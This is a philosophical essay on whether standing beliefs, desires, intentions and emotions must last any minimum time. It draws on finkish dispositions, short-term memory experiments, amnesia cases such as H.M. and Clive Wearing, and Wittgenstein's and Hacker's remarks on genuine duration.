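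In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin showed that a disposition can't be defined by a simple conditional such as "a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it if a conductor touched it". He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow from this wire if a conductor touched it, but the wire is dead before contact. In Stout's example, the device works in reverse and makes a live wire dead on contact, so current would not flow even though the wire is live before contact. Philosophers call dispositions that would vanish when tested "finkish".

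David Lewis proposed a repair in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Put roughly, a thing is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if:

- it has some intrinsic property *B* at *t*, and
- if it were to undergo *s* at *t* and keep *B* until some later time *t′*, then *s* and its having *B* would together cause it to give *r*.

The reverse electro-fink is no longer a counterexample, because the wire has a property that would produce a current if the wire kept it. The device only stops the wire from keeping that property.

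Lewis's definition mentions a stretch of time, from *t* to *t′*, only in its "if" clause. The stretch has to be long enough for the response to happen, such as the second it takes the man to reach for his coffee. But he can have the disposition now without actually keeping the relevant property for that second. So the fact that responses take time does not support requiring a minimum duration.

Some brief beliefs may be finkish, in that asking about them can remove them. A guest at a party has just learned a stranger's name and would have used it in her next sentence, but when someone asks her for it, she gets flustered and forgets it. Her failure to answer doesn't show that she didn't know the name a moment earlier. A correct answer doesn't always show that someone already had the belief, either. A passenger who has paid no attention to the road glances at the mirror when the driver asks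 about the left lane, and answers correctly. The question caused him to form the belief, much as the electro-fink makes a dead wire live. How people respond when prompted is therefore good evidence of a standing state, but it can't define one.

### Three letters and a distracting task

Psychologists have measured how long people remember a short item when it is hard to rehearse. *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items* (1959), by Lloyd and Margaret Peterson, describes an experiment with 24 students. Each student heard three consonants, followed immediately by a three-digit number. To make rehearsing the letters hard, the student had to count backwards from the number in threes or fours until a light signalled them to recall the letters. The delay was 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 seconds, and each student did eight trials at every delay. They recalled roughly 80 per cent of the letter groups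 after 3 seconds and only about 10 per cent after 18.

Many psychologists took the result to show that an unrehearsed memory trace decays within seconds. Keppel and Underwood (1962) challenged this by looking separately at each person's first trial, on which people forgot hardly anything, even after 18 seconds. They forgot more over the next few trials, apparently because earlier letters interfered with later ones. Wickens, Born and Allen (1963) found that recall recovered when the material changed, for example from letters to digits. Interference may not be the whole explanation, since Baddeley and Scott (1971) tested each person only once and still found some forgetting, mostly within the first five seconds.

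For the episode requirement, the successes matter more than the failures. A student who counts backwards for 18 seconds and then reports the right letters retained them while she was doing something else. The counting may not have stopped all rehearsal, and Muter (1980) found much faster forgetting when people did not expect a test, so some of the Petersons' students may have rehearsed the letters between subtractions. But they would have had to do so very often to keep the letters active throughout. A student who is ready to report the letters also presumably believes that those were the letters she heard, even if remembering them is not itself a belief.

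The dispute about what causes forgetting bears on whether brief states are brief by nature. If memory traces decay, the letters would have been forgotten whatever happened. If interference removes the traces, "short-lived" describes what happened to the state rather than what kind of state it was. The letters might have lasted much longer with less interference, just as Jones's number might have if Smith had missed the lottery results.

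### Holding information without sustained firing

The brain might hold the letters by keeping certain neurons firing. In 1971 Fuster and Alexander recorded cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that kept firing during the delay between when the monkeys saw an experimenter hide food and when they reached for it. For decades, sustained firing was the standard explanation of working memory.

"Activity-silent" accounts are an alternative. In a model by Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), a burst of firing leaves extra calcium in the nerve endings, which strengthens the cells' connections for about a second. The cells can then stop firing. A later input that doesn't target any particular group of cells makes the same group fire again, because its connections are still stronger than those of other groups. Occasional bursts renew the effect.

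In *Dynamic Hidden States Underlying Working-Memory-Guided Behavior* (2017), Wolff and colleagues looked for such hidden traces. People memorised the angles of striped patterns while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. During the delay that followed, the experimenters flashed a neutral image. From the brain's response to the flash, they could work out the angle of a pattern that a person would need only later, even where they could not detect it in the activity before the flash. When they told people that they could forget a pattern, its trace disappeared from the response.

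Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2021 and concluded that the memories had been electrically active all along. They argued that the flash made a faint signal easier to read by reducing the noise around it. Researchers have not settled whether working memory can ever persist without ongoing electrical activity.

The answer would affect how to classify the remembered angle. If the storage is silent, the angle is standing both on Bartlett's view, which identifies standing states with stability, and on the view that a state is standing when it isn't engaged with others. If low-level firing carries the information, Bartlett might have to count the angle as occurrent even while nothing uses it, but it would still be standing on the engagement view. On either account of the storage, people keep the angle for some seconds while they deal with another pattern and then answer from it,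 so the existence of brief standing states doesn't depend on which account is correct.

### Paper dogs and fading numbers

In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2013) argues that people cannot entertain a proposition without believing it. Someone who hears the words "dogs are made out of paper" thereby believes that they are. On his view, this belief survives even when the hearer rejects the proposition. Rejection is a separate, effortful step that weakens the new belief and strengthens its opposite, leaving the hearer with two contradictory beliefs, of which the stronger prevails in most contexts.

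One experiment he relies on taught people the meanings of nonsense words. A sentence such as "A suffa is a cloud" appeared on a screen, followed by "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded and people had to press a button, which distracted them. When questioned at the end, they were right about 55 per cent of the true sentences without an interruption and 58 per cent with one. For the false sentences, the interruption cut accuracy from 55 to 35 per cent. People seemed to accept sentences automatically and then fail to reject the false ones if they were distracted.

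In another experiment, people read crime reports containing details they knew to be false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Those who could concentrate recommended 6 years when the false details favoured the criminal and 7 when they made the crime look worse. Those who also had to watch for the digit 5 recommended 5 and 11 years respectively. The false details had acted as premises, which Mandelbaum requires of beliefs. He also requires that beliefs can be true or false, that perception can produce them, and that they combine with desires to cause behaviour, but his list includes no minimum duration.

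But Hasson and colleagues found that interruptions did not have this lopsided effect when it was informative to learn that a statement was false, as with "this person owns a television". Mandelbaum replies that people think longer about somebody who has no television, and so remember better that the statement was false. That is plausible, but it makes the experiments harder to interpret as tests of belief alone.

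Suppose that, contrary to Mandelbaum, rejection wiped out the new belief completely. The hearer would have believed for a fraction of a second that dogs are paper, and the belief would have been active the whole time, because she was considering it. It would fail the episode requirement if a belief must actually survive to meet it. But it could still pass if possible survival is enough, because she might have kept the belief if a tone had distracted her before she rejected it.

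Dispositionalists can avoid this odd result by denying that she believed it. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) compares having contradictory beliefs to having the full profile of an extravert and of an introvert at once. Someone who laughs at the idea that dogs are made of paper, and would happily bath a dog, has almost none of the dispositions that go with believing it. Denying the belief seems right in this case, but it is harder to accept for the distracted readers of the crime reports, who did act on what they had read.

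Forgetting raises a similar disagreement about when a belief ends. In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel describes being halfway through forgetting the telephone number of his last flat in Berkeley. At first he could recall it easily. Later it took effort and sometimes didn't come, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. He thought he might next be able only to recognize it in a list, and that in ten years it might be gone. He calls such cases "in-between" believing. With one prompt he may be certain of the number and with another have no idea, so his confidence doesn't fall smoothly from high to low. He thinks that once we have described all these dispositions, there is no further fact about whether he really believes that this was his number.

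Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the case looks indeterminate only because its description leaves too much out. Either the mind no longer stores the number, or it stores the number but has trouble retrieving it. Tests of recall and recognition under different conditions could tell these failures apart. This answer assumes that memory keeps the kind of record that representationalists need. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, draws on cognitive psychology to argue that there are no stored beliefs if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it.

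If Schwitzgebel is right, many standing states have no exact duration. Brief states can also fade. One of the Petersons' students might forget two of the three letters but still recognise the group if she saw it. For a few seconds she would be in between having the belief and lacking it, as Schwitzgebel was for years. Her case is unclear because she lacks some of the dispositions, and it would be just as unclear if she stayed in that condition for a decade.

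### When new information does not stay

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known for decades as H.M., kept most of his older knowledge and could hold a conversation, but he formed almost no lasting new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He did so for at least 15 minutes by working on it continuously. He remembered the 8, subtracted it from 17, the sum of the digits, and split the remaining 9 into 5 and 4. About a minute after the conversation turned to something else, he had forgotten the number and did not know that anyone had given him one.

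Molaison remembered 584 for long enough that it would satisfy a ten-minute duration requirement. But he remembered it only while he worked on it, so it is a poor example of a standing state. The coffee drinker's belief about the bookshelf is a good example, even though it lasted a small fraction of that time. Schwitzgebel excuses a disposition's failure to show itself when the failure is confined to unusual circumstances, such as a brief blackout. This doesn't excuse Molaison's failure to recall the number a minute after he stopped working on it, because no rest or change of subject would have brought it back.

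People with amnesia may still have new standing beliefs. Baddeley and Warrington (1970) gave amnesic patients a version of the Petersons' task and found that they forgot no faster than other patients. Some later studies, especially of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows heavy drinking, found that amnesic patients did forget faster. But at least some people with severe amnesia can remember a few letters after several seconds of counting. During those seconds, they seem to have what the Petersons' students had.

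Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost the ability to retain new experiences for more than a few moments after a brain infection in 1985. His diary is full of entries recording that he has just woken up for the first time, many of which he later crossed out because he did not accept them. He is more accurately described as having formed this belief thousands of times than as having held it for years, although his readiness to form it has lasted. His wife, Deborah, describes him holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. Each time he uncovered it, he took it for a new one, although he could feel that it had not moved. But he always knew that she was his wife, and that belief survived without any new learning.

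Transient global amnesia produces a similar state in people whose memory is otherwise normal. An attack comes on suddenly, usually lasts a few hours and by definition ends within a day. The patient knows who she is but asks where she is every few minutes, however often someone tells her. She typically never regains her memory of most of those hours. During an attack, her husband might tell her that they are in hospital and talk with her briefly about their daughter before a nurse asks whether she knows where she is. If she says "in hospital" without looking around, she had a standing belief, even if she asks her husband the same thing two minutes later. The belief formed in the usual way, had the usual immediate effects and was unusual only in how briefly it lasted.

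Amnesia can also leave a person with only some of the dispositions that normally make up a belief. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported pricking an amnesic patient with a pin hidden in his hand. She soon forgot the incident, but she pulled her hand back when he next reached for it. When he pressed her for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. A dispositionalist can call this in-between believing. A representationalist can say that she had stored something that guided her hand but was mostly unavailable when she tried to explain herself.

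New preferences can outlast the memory of how they arose. People generally come to like what they have chosen more and what they have rejected less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a study by Lieberman and colleagues (2001) in which amnesic patients ranked pictures, chose between some of them, and ranked them again. The patients' preferences shifted in the same way, though they had little or no memory of choosing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe the effect as considerably larger in amnesia, but Lieberman and colleagues reported only that the patients changed about as much as healthy people. The weaker result still suggests that a new preference can outlast the choice that produced it, even in someone who would soon deny having seen the pictures.

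The last case is a person who remembers information all day and loses it overnight. *Losing Memories Overnight* (Smith et al., 2010) describes a woman, F.L., who said that after a car accident her memory was normal during each day but sleep erased it. She remembered material from earlier the same day moderately well, but remembered none of the material she knew was from a previous day. When the researchers secretly mixed the previous day's material with the current day's, she did about equally well on both. Her brain had evidently kept more than she could report, and the researchers concluded that her amnesia was probably psychological in origin.

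Suppose someone's memory really worked as F.L. described hers. She has lunch with her sister at noon, and at three o'clock she is repairing a bicycle and not thinking about lunch. If a neighbour asked, she would say whom she had eaten with, and if she found her sister's scarf on a chair, she would know how it got there. It is hard to see what her belief about lunch lacks at that point. If it isn't a standing belief because it will be gone by morning, then she relies on information about the day every afternoon but believes it only while she is using it.

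In *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise 2016), an evil demon creates Vic at noon as the exact mental twin of Ric, who has lived an ordinary life. Frise holds that Vic has Ric's stored beliefs at that instant, because a belief is stored as long as it is in no way before the mind, whether or not the person held it earlier. If so, a standing belief need not actually have outlasted any episode.

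The two cases aren't quite parallel. Someone could accept that Vic has standing beliefs but deny that the bicycle repairer does, on the grounds that storage must be for later use. But her belief about lunch does have later uses, in connection with the neighbour's question and the scarf on the chair. It stays available until she goes to bed, and people mostly need information about a day's lunch on that same day.

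## Attitudes said to take time: love, grief and settled desire

Love and grief are the most likely examples of attitudes that need time, if any do. Someone who claimed to have loved a colleague from 3.15 until 3.16 would sound as if they were joking or had picked the wrong word, whereas a belief about a coffee cup can be brief without seeming defective. A defender of the duration requirement might hope that standing beliefs and desires resemble love and grief in this respect.

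In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether someone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, no matter what came before or after. The question concerns both duration and isolation, and the remarks that follow address isolation. Wittgenstein imagines sitting in his room, hoping that someone will bring him money, and then cutting one minute out of its context. The words he spoke in that minute would no longer belong to the same language, and money might not exist. He compares this with a coronation, in which placing the crown on the king's head takes a few seconds. In familiar surroundings this is a splendid act, but where gold is the cheapest metal and people find its shine vulgar, the crown is a parody of a respectable hat.

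A coronation needs the right surroundings, but the crowning takes very little time. Hope may be similar. Suppose a boy has been missing for two days, and his mother sees headlights turn into the drive. For a second she hopes this car is bringing him home, then sees it is a taxi for the neighbours. The two days of waiting help make her state one of hope, but her hope about the car lasted only a second. Wittgenstein's question therefore supports a requirement about context better than one about duration.

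Wittgenstein's remarks on grief come closer to a duration requirement. He writes that "grief" describes a pattern that recurs with variations "in the tapestry of life". If a man's expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, neither would follow its characteristic course. It sounds normal to say that someone felt violent pain for a second, but odd to say the same of deep grief, and he seems to doubt that this is only because it seldom happens.

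Yet he allows that a person may be feeling grief now, just as they may be playing chess now. If a fire alarm rings as White picks up the first pawn, the players were already playing chess, even though nobody can play an ordinary game in one second. Similarly, a man who faints a second after hearing that his wife has died may already have been grieving, because a pattern can be under way even if it is never completed.

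### Putting love to the test

In *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of remarks, Wittgenstein (1967) denies that love is a feeling. People put love to the test, he writes, but not pain. People say that love can't have been real if it ended so quickly, but nobody says this about pain.

Mole explains the contrast with a distinction from metaphysics. Something *endures* if everything essential to it is present at each moment of its existence. It *perdures* if it has parts spread over time, such as a beginning, a middle and an end, and some of its essential features are distributed among those parts. On Mole's reading, pain endures and love perdures. Everything essential to a pain is present from the first moment, so a patient could start a stopwatch when it begins. When someone begins to love, something essential is still to come, so nobody is in a position to start the watch then, though there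 may be a fact about when the love began. Love also differs from a winning goal, because the goal is over before the rest of the match makes it the winner, whereas what makes an episode one of love is part of the episode itself.

An enduring state can be arbitrarily brief, since any moment of it contains everything it needs, but a perduring one must last long enough to go through all its parts. This does not set a fixed minimum, because the parts can pass quickly. Wittgenstein says that rage flares up, abates and vanishes, and a driver who is cut off at a roundabout may go through all of that in four seconds. Mole also allows that one word can cover both kinds of state. Joy on a sunny day may persist without developing, as a pain does, whereas enjoying a triumph may have stages that must come in a certain order.

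Love is a doubtful example of perdurance, however. Wittgenstein says that emotions have a course, and his examples are rage, joy, depression and fear. A few remarks later he suggests that one could call love and hatred emotional dispositions, along with fear in one sense, because fearing someone "chronically" differs from feeling acute fear. People can test a disposition even if it has no parts spread over time. If a footbridge collapses under the first person to cross it, it was already too weak before the crossing. If a man's devotion to his fiancée ends when she loses her money, people may conclude that he never loved her. They probably mean that he lacked the right disposition all along, not that the engagement was too short.

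To separate these explanations, suppose that a woman falls in love in March and dies in an accident in April, before anything tests her love. If love must unfold over a long period, she was not in love, which seems wrong. Mole could reply that a month is long enough for the necessary parts of love to occur. If she had died the same afternoon, it would be less clear that she was in love, but also less clear that she had the right dispositions.

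Vic, whom a demon creates at noon as a mental twin of Ric, is a purer test of Wittgenstein's question because he has no earlier life. Suppose the demon destroys him a second later. It is fairly easy to accept that Vic believed for that second that Paris is in France, but harder to accept that he loved Ric's wife, whom he had never met. The difficulty seems to be that he has no past with her, and an extra hour alone in an empty room would not give him one. Love may depend on history in a way that most beliefs do not, which would make it a poor model for them.

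### One state, dormant or active

Stout accepts that emotions show themselves in patterns over time but denies that the emotions themselves have parts spread over time. Most philosophers of emotion hold that words such as "angry" have two senses. George Pitcher wrote in 1965 that a person frightened by a face at the window has an emotion in an occurrent sense, while a person jealous of his landlord has one in a dispositional sense, since he may not be feeling it at the moment. Stout argues that "angry" has only one sense, which applies equally to a father when he is jumping on his hat over a crashed car and when he is calmly feeding the cat.

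He compares an emotion to an engine's power to drive a car at 100 miles an hour. The engine has this power when the ignition is off, when the car is racing along, and when a brick wall holds the car back while its wheels spin. The wall is like self-control. The father would be just as angry if he were raging inwardly but keeping a calm face.

Peter Goldie described emotions as complex, episodic and dynamic, with elements that come and go. Stout replies that this confuses an emotion with the ways people manifest it. Someone who knows what xylem does in plants may explain it in many stages, but her knowledge does not have stages. He says the same about grief. A widower may weep at the funeral, avoid a certain café all winter and laugh again in spring. This mourning takes months, but on Stout's view the widower may be in a single state of grief throughout.

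If so, the oddness of "deep grief for a second" needs another explanation. Perhaps it is hard to imagine what could end a deep grief so quickly. Suppose a hospital rings a woman to say that her brother has died, and a moment later the caller says he has the wrong family. She might well say that she was overcome with grief for a moment. One could object that she felt only shock, and that her grief would have come later. But this objection concerns which state she was in, not how long it lasted, since a slower correction would not have changed what she felt in the first second.

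On Stout's account, a dispositional state can begin at the same moment as its first manifestation. A walker meets a snarling dog on a mountain path, is instantly terrified and runs away. She acquires a disposition and manifests it at once, as Stout's circuit does when someone closes the switch. Out of the dog's range she calms down but is still frightened of it, and if she has to go back past it, she manifests the same fear again. No separate, dispositional fear begins when the terror subsides. Stout thinks the same holds for beliefs and desires. His account leaves open whether a fear that ends while the walker is still running was ever a standing one, which depends on whether a standing state must actually outlast the episode in which it is manifested or only be able to.

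### Doors, mangoes and degrees

Wittgenstein's contrast between love and pain suggests that we can test other attitudes by asking whether an early end gives us reason to doubt that they were ever real.

An ordinary belief need not last any minimum time. A removal man walking backwards with a wardrobe believes that the door behind him is open, and he forgets about it once he is through. Nobody would deny that he believed it. He had everything the belief required at each moment he held it, so it seems to endure in Mole's sense.

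Some descriptions of belief do require time. *Philosophical Investigations* contrasts believing that a chair will bear one's weight, without ever thinking it might collapse, with holding fast to a belief in spite of everything someone did. Holding fast may involve struggling repeatedly to keep the belief. A mother who holds fast to her belief in her son's innocence through a trial has to face the evidence as it comes, over weeks. These successive parts belong to the holding fast. On the first morning, the bus driver who brought her to court may believe exactly what she believes, and he may forget the case by lunchtime.

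A craving is even more like pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes Janet, who suddenly craves a mango when she has none and is unwilling to go shopping. If the craving passed in two minutes, that would be no reason to deny that she had it. For those two minutes, she would still have been disposed to get a mango if doing so were more convenient.

A desire to finish a degree is harder to classify. Suppose a student leaves an inspiring lecture wanting to finish her degree, but stops caring an hour later when a friend mentions a party. People might say she never really wanted to finish. Suppose another student leaves the same lecture with the same desire and loses it after an hour because of a head injury. Nobody would say she never really wanted to finish. Both desires lasted an hour, so people must be judging by something other than duration. Most likely they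 take the first student's change of mind as evidence that her desire was weak from the start, since she would have given it up for almost anything.

"Lifelong" in "lifelong commitment" may describe what a person is committed to or how long the commitment lasted, and only the second sense requires a lifetime. A bride who promises to stay with her husband for life has made a lifelong commitment in the first sense, even if she dies outside the church. The encyclopedia's discussion of desires for tea brings out a similar point about content. Wanting to drink a cup in the near future differs from wanting to drink one someday, but neither description specifies how long the want lasts. An obituary that praises a woman's lifelong commitment to prison reform uses the second sense. Nobody could have truthfully praised her for a lifelong commitment when she was twenty, though she may have had the same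 commitment then.

One argument for a minimum duration concerns actions that take a long time. Mole discusses an example from Wittgenstein in which a man can do a calculation only while his pulse stays above a certain level. The calculation takes a minute and a half, and his pulse will drop at noon. At one minute to noon, he could be partway through the calculation if he had started earlier, but he no longer has time to start and finish it. Similarly, a man might commit himself to looking after his disabled brother for life, when this commitment will vanish in an hour. He will not carry it out, so one might deny that he is disposed to.

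But people carry out a commitment one step at a time, even if they keep it for forty years. Within the hour he may turn down a job abroad and ring a builder about a ramp, and his commitment would explain both.

### Passing wants and settled concerns

Perhaps "desire" covers states of different kinds. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers disagree about whether wishes, cravings, goals and preferences are fundamentally one mental state or many. Similarly, *Philosophical Investigations* suggests that "I'm expecting him" may mean only that I would be surprised if he didn't come, or that I am eagerly awaiting him. Wittgenstein imagines a language with different verbs for these cases, and more than one verb where we speak of believing or hoping. Such a language might have one word for a passer-by's one-minute want for an ice cream and another for a parent's concern for a child.

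On the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account, as the encyclopedia describes it, a person who cares about someone is motivated to act for that person's welfare, tends to notice things that affect it, and has matching emotions, such as fear when that person is in danger and relief when all goes well. Because relief has to follow the danger, showing all of these emotions takes time. But someone can be disposed to feel relief before there is any reason for it. If caring consists of such dispositions, it could in principle be brief, although people would rarely have reason to call something so brief caring.

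Harry Frankfurt's work supports tying care and love more closely to time. Jech describes care and love in Frankfurt's account as "deep structures" of agency, which explain unified patterns in a life and not just individual actions. Desire is a surface feature that these structures help to explain. If a concern is by definition whatever unifies years of someone's conduct, it has to last for years. This would justify a minimum duration for concerns in that sense, but not for desires in general, since Janet's craving unifies nothing beyond a couple of minutes.

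### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Intentions might seem to need time because they help people to organise their actions over time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that they do this by resisting reconsideration. Once a woman has decided to take the eight o'clock train on Friday, she normally stops comparing it with the coach. She can buy a ticket, ask her sister to meet her and decline a dinner invitation that evening. A mere desire to take the train would not settle the matter.

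If all of her intentions vanished within a minute, she could not plan anything, and one might doubt that they were intentions. But a particular intention may be brief. Suppose the railway announces a strike a minute after she decides, and she sensibly drops the plan. During that minute she would still have declined the dinner invitation, and she would not have reconsidered just because a coach went past, which is the kind of reconsideration an intention should resist. Bratman's point therefore requires that an intention tend to last through such distractions, not that it actually last for any length of time.

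*Philosophical Investigations* discusses intentions that last only a moment. Someone says, "For a moment I was going to deceive him", meaning that he was about to pretend to be ill. Wittgenstein asks how the speaker can be certain when his thoughts and actions were so rudimentary, and answers that one must consider the history of the incident. Certain things had to come first for the speaker to have had that momentary intention. As with hope, the requirement is about context. Elsewhere in the same discussion, someone says "At that moment I hated him", which sounds quite natural, although *Zettel* suggests calling hatred a disposition.

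It is less clear how a momentary intention could resist reconsideration. Suppose a man opens his mouth to tell his manager that he has a migraine, sees her reach for her car keys to drive him home, and says good morning instead. If he would still have told her had she only looked busy, his intention had some stability, and her kindness overcame it. If any passing thought would have stopped him, he was probably only tempted to tell her.

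## Surviving a change of attention

A toothache and a belief can both last all morning, but a change of attention affects them differently. Suppose someone has a toothache and also believes that her dentist has moved to Leeds. During an absorbing phone call, the toothache may fade, then come back when the call ends. She may also stop thinking about Leeds during the call, but nobody would say that her belief faded and came back.

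In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein marks this difference by saying that some mental phenomena have "genuine duration". Sensations have it, since people can say when a sensation begins and ends, and so do emotions. Intention does not, and he denies that it is a state of consciousness. He never defines the term, but he offers some tests for it. Where there is genuine duration, you can ask someone to pay attention and signal when the noise or picture changes. Nobody can watch themselves forgetting a fact in that way. He had some doubts about this test, and objects in a marginal note that people can't follow their own mental images with attention either. Another test is timing with a stopwatch, which can't be done with knowledge, ability or understanding.

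Mole holds that knowledge has a genuine duration even though it cannot be timed with a stopwatch. In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, the Wittgenstein scholar P. M. S. Hacker applies the term "genuine duration" only to what sleep or distraction can interrupt, so dispositions have duration but not *genuine* duration. Mole and Hacker could agree that Smith knew Jones's number for a minute and differ only over whether to call that minute a genuine duration. Hacker's usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes what sleep or distraction can interrupt from what lasts through them.

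Wittgenstein also suggests that states of consciousness differ from dispositions in that one cannot find out by spot-checks whether "they" are still going on, but it is unclear which of the two "they" refers to. Christopher Peacocke took it to mean the dispositions. Morelli, in *De-naturalizing dispositions*, argues that it means the states of consciousness, and her reading makes better sense of the contrast. Suppose a nurse asks a patient at noon and again at one whether his head aches, and he says yes both times. The headache may still have stopped for half an hour in between. If she also asks for his address and he knows it both times, thinking only about lunch in between does not interrupt his knowledge. There would be a gap only if he had forgotten the address and learned it again.

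### What counts as an interruption

Wittgenstein observes that people hardly ever say they have believed something "uninterruptedly" since yesterday. An interruption of belief would be a period of unbelief, not of attention to something else. In a remark quoted by Morelli (*Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, vol. 2, remark 45), he says more generally that a disposition "is not interrupted by a break in consciousness or a shift in attention". He counts believing, knowing, understanding and intending as dispositions, though he adds that he is using the word only "for the moment".

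This looks like the attention requirement, but he adds in parentheses that it is not a causal remark. Morelli (2018), in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*, takes it to be about which expressions make sense. We can say "I have been having toothache since yesterday" but not "I have been continuously understanding since yesterday night". If she is right, the remark implies that turning one's attention away does not by itself interrupt a belief, but not that the belief will still be there afterwards. A distraction can end a belief, just as the lottery results made Smith forget Jones's number.

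So the remark does not establish the attention requirement. Someone could accept all of it and still hold that Smith had a standing belief about the number until the lottery results came on. To rule that out, a defender of the requirement must also claim that a state was never a standing one if a distraction would destroy it.

### Hacker on belief and mental states

Hacker uses genuine duration to argue that belief is not a mental state. The argument has four steps:

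1. Mental states, properly so called, are states of consciousness, such as moods, bouts of emotion and concentration.
2. Distraction can interrupt states of consciousness. A friend's visit relieves someone's melancholy, which floods back when the friend leaves. A telephone call breaks a person's concentration, and she resumes it later.
3. Distraction cannot interrupt a belief.
4. Therefore, belief is not a mental state.

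In support of the third step, Hacker points out that we ask "Do you still believe the story?" but never "Are you still believing the story?" He allows that a belief can be intermittent. A juror might think the defendant guilty on Monday, give this up on Tuesday after hearing an alibi, and return to it on Wednesday when the alibi collapses. Her belief is intermittent because she abandoned and regained it. Another juror, who thinks the defendant guilty all week but forgets about the trial over dinner every evening, does not have an intermittent belief.

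Wittgenstein had made the same point about intention. He imagines asking someone who intends to leave tomorrow whether he has this intention the whole time or intermittently. Wittgenstein compares looking for the intention to opening a drawer and finding it empty, because the person is looking among his sensations. Having an intention intermittently would mean forming it, dropping it and taking it up again.

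Forgetting, like disbelief, can create a gap in a belief. A man who forgets his locker number at the swimming pool and reads it again on his wristband has lost a belief and regained it, though he never thought the number was wrong. If "a time of unbelief" includes simply lacking the belief, as it should, then distraction can produce an intermittent belief by making the person forget. This is compatible with Hacker's third step, since a belief does not lapse merely because it is out of mind.

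Many philosophers would reject the first step. As Hacker acknowledges, Donald Davidson called beliefs states of mind, John Searle called them mental states with a content, and Timothy Williamson treated believing as the paradigm of a mental state. They can accept that distraction doesn't interrupt belief and conclude that some mental states are not states of consciousness. Hacker says that a person remains in a state of good health or poverty while asleep, so he accepts that people can be in states without genuine duration. The disagreement is over what makes a state *mental*. Those who use the word broadly can say that a belief is mental because it is about something, or because it combines with desires to produce action.

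Hacker resists loose talk of states. A lawn may be green, but nobody would say that it was in a green state, though they might say that it was in a well-kept state. He suggests that part of the explanation is that a thing can be in a certain state only if it could fail to be in that state and still be the same thing. But belief passes this test, since the woman with toothache could learn that her dentist never moved to Leeds and still be the same woman. Hacker is right that "in a state of believing" is not an English idiom, but that seems a weak basis for deciding what kind of thing a belief is. He also agrees that people often acquire beliefs at a particular time, have them for a while and then lose them, which is enough for us to ask how long a belief must last.

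Schwitzgebel's dispositional account lets us keep Hacker's contrast without accepting his conclusion. On this account, the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences. If the woman meets her dentist in the local bakery, her surprise has genuine duration, and a shout from the street could cut it short. Her disposition to be surprised was there all morning, whatever she was attending to. Hacker would reject this account too, because he denies that belief is either a disposition or a mental state.

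The contrast between the two ways of lasting holds despite this dispute, but it doesn't sort attitudes as neatly as Hacker's examples suggest. One of Wittgenstein's characters is whistling, and explains his good mood by saying that he hopes N will come today. He wasn't thinking of N while he whistled, yet it would be wrong to say that he stopped hoping when he began to whistle. Another character expects an explosion at any moment and stares at a book without reading it. If a friend got him absorbed in a story, his nervous waiting would stop for a while, but he would still believe that the explosion was coming. Distraction can therefore interrupt one part of hoping or expecting while another part continues.

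### The bittern in the reeds

A birdwatcher sees a brown shape in the reeds and takes it for a bittern. For two seconds she thinks about nothing else. Then the wind turns the shape around, and she sees that it is a feed sack. She loses the belief because she discovers that it is false, not because she is distracted, and it never survives a change of attention.

Her belief that there was a bittern behind her might have survived an interruption. If her brother had tugged at her sleeve after one second and asked for the sandwiches, she would probably have turned round, found them in the rucksack, and told him about the bittern. By contrast, a man copying a long serial number from a boiler mutters the last six digits for two seconds while he writes them down, then forgets them. If someone had tugged at his sleeve while he was muttering, he would have had to look at the boiler again.

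On the actual version of the attention requirement, neither of them had a standing belief, because nobody distracted either of them. On the possible version, only the birdwatcher had one. That seems right, because during those two seconds only she had something she could have stopped attending to and come back to. Whether her brother was hungry made no difference to what she had before he spoke.

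One might still hesitate to call her belief a standing one, since it was at work the whole time. It was standing if the word describes a kind of state that could remain when not at work, even if it never does. If the word instead describes a phase in which a belief actually remains without being at work, her belief never reached it. The first sense matters more for deciding whether brief states differ in kind from lasting ones, since her belief may have missed the phase only because the sack turned round too soon.

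The possible version is harder to check. Nobody can go back and interrupt the birdwatcher, but an experimenter could interrupt people like her. Suppose he shows the shape to 200 people and, after one second, turns 100 of them, chosen at random, away from the reeds and asks them to add two numbers. If 90 of these can then say what they saw, about 90 of the other 100 probably also had beliefs that would have survived, because he chose at random. He can't tell which 90, so he can be fairly confident about any one of the other 100, but not certain.

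Wittgenstein describes a similar interruption. If you stop someone in the middle of fluent, unprepared speech and ask what he was going to say, he can often finish the sentence. Wittgenstein asks whether this ability is our reason for saying that the rest of the sentence was already before his mind, rather than a result of its having been there. Likewise, if the birdwatcher could report the bittern after an interruption, that would show that she had kept something, but not that she had kept a picture or a sentence before her mind while looking for the sandwiches.

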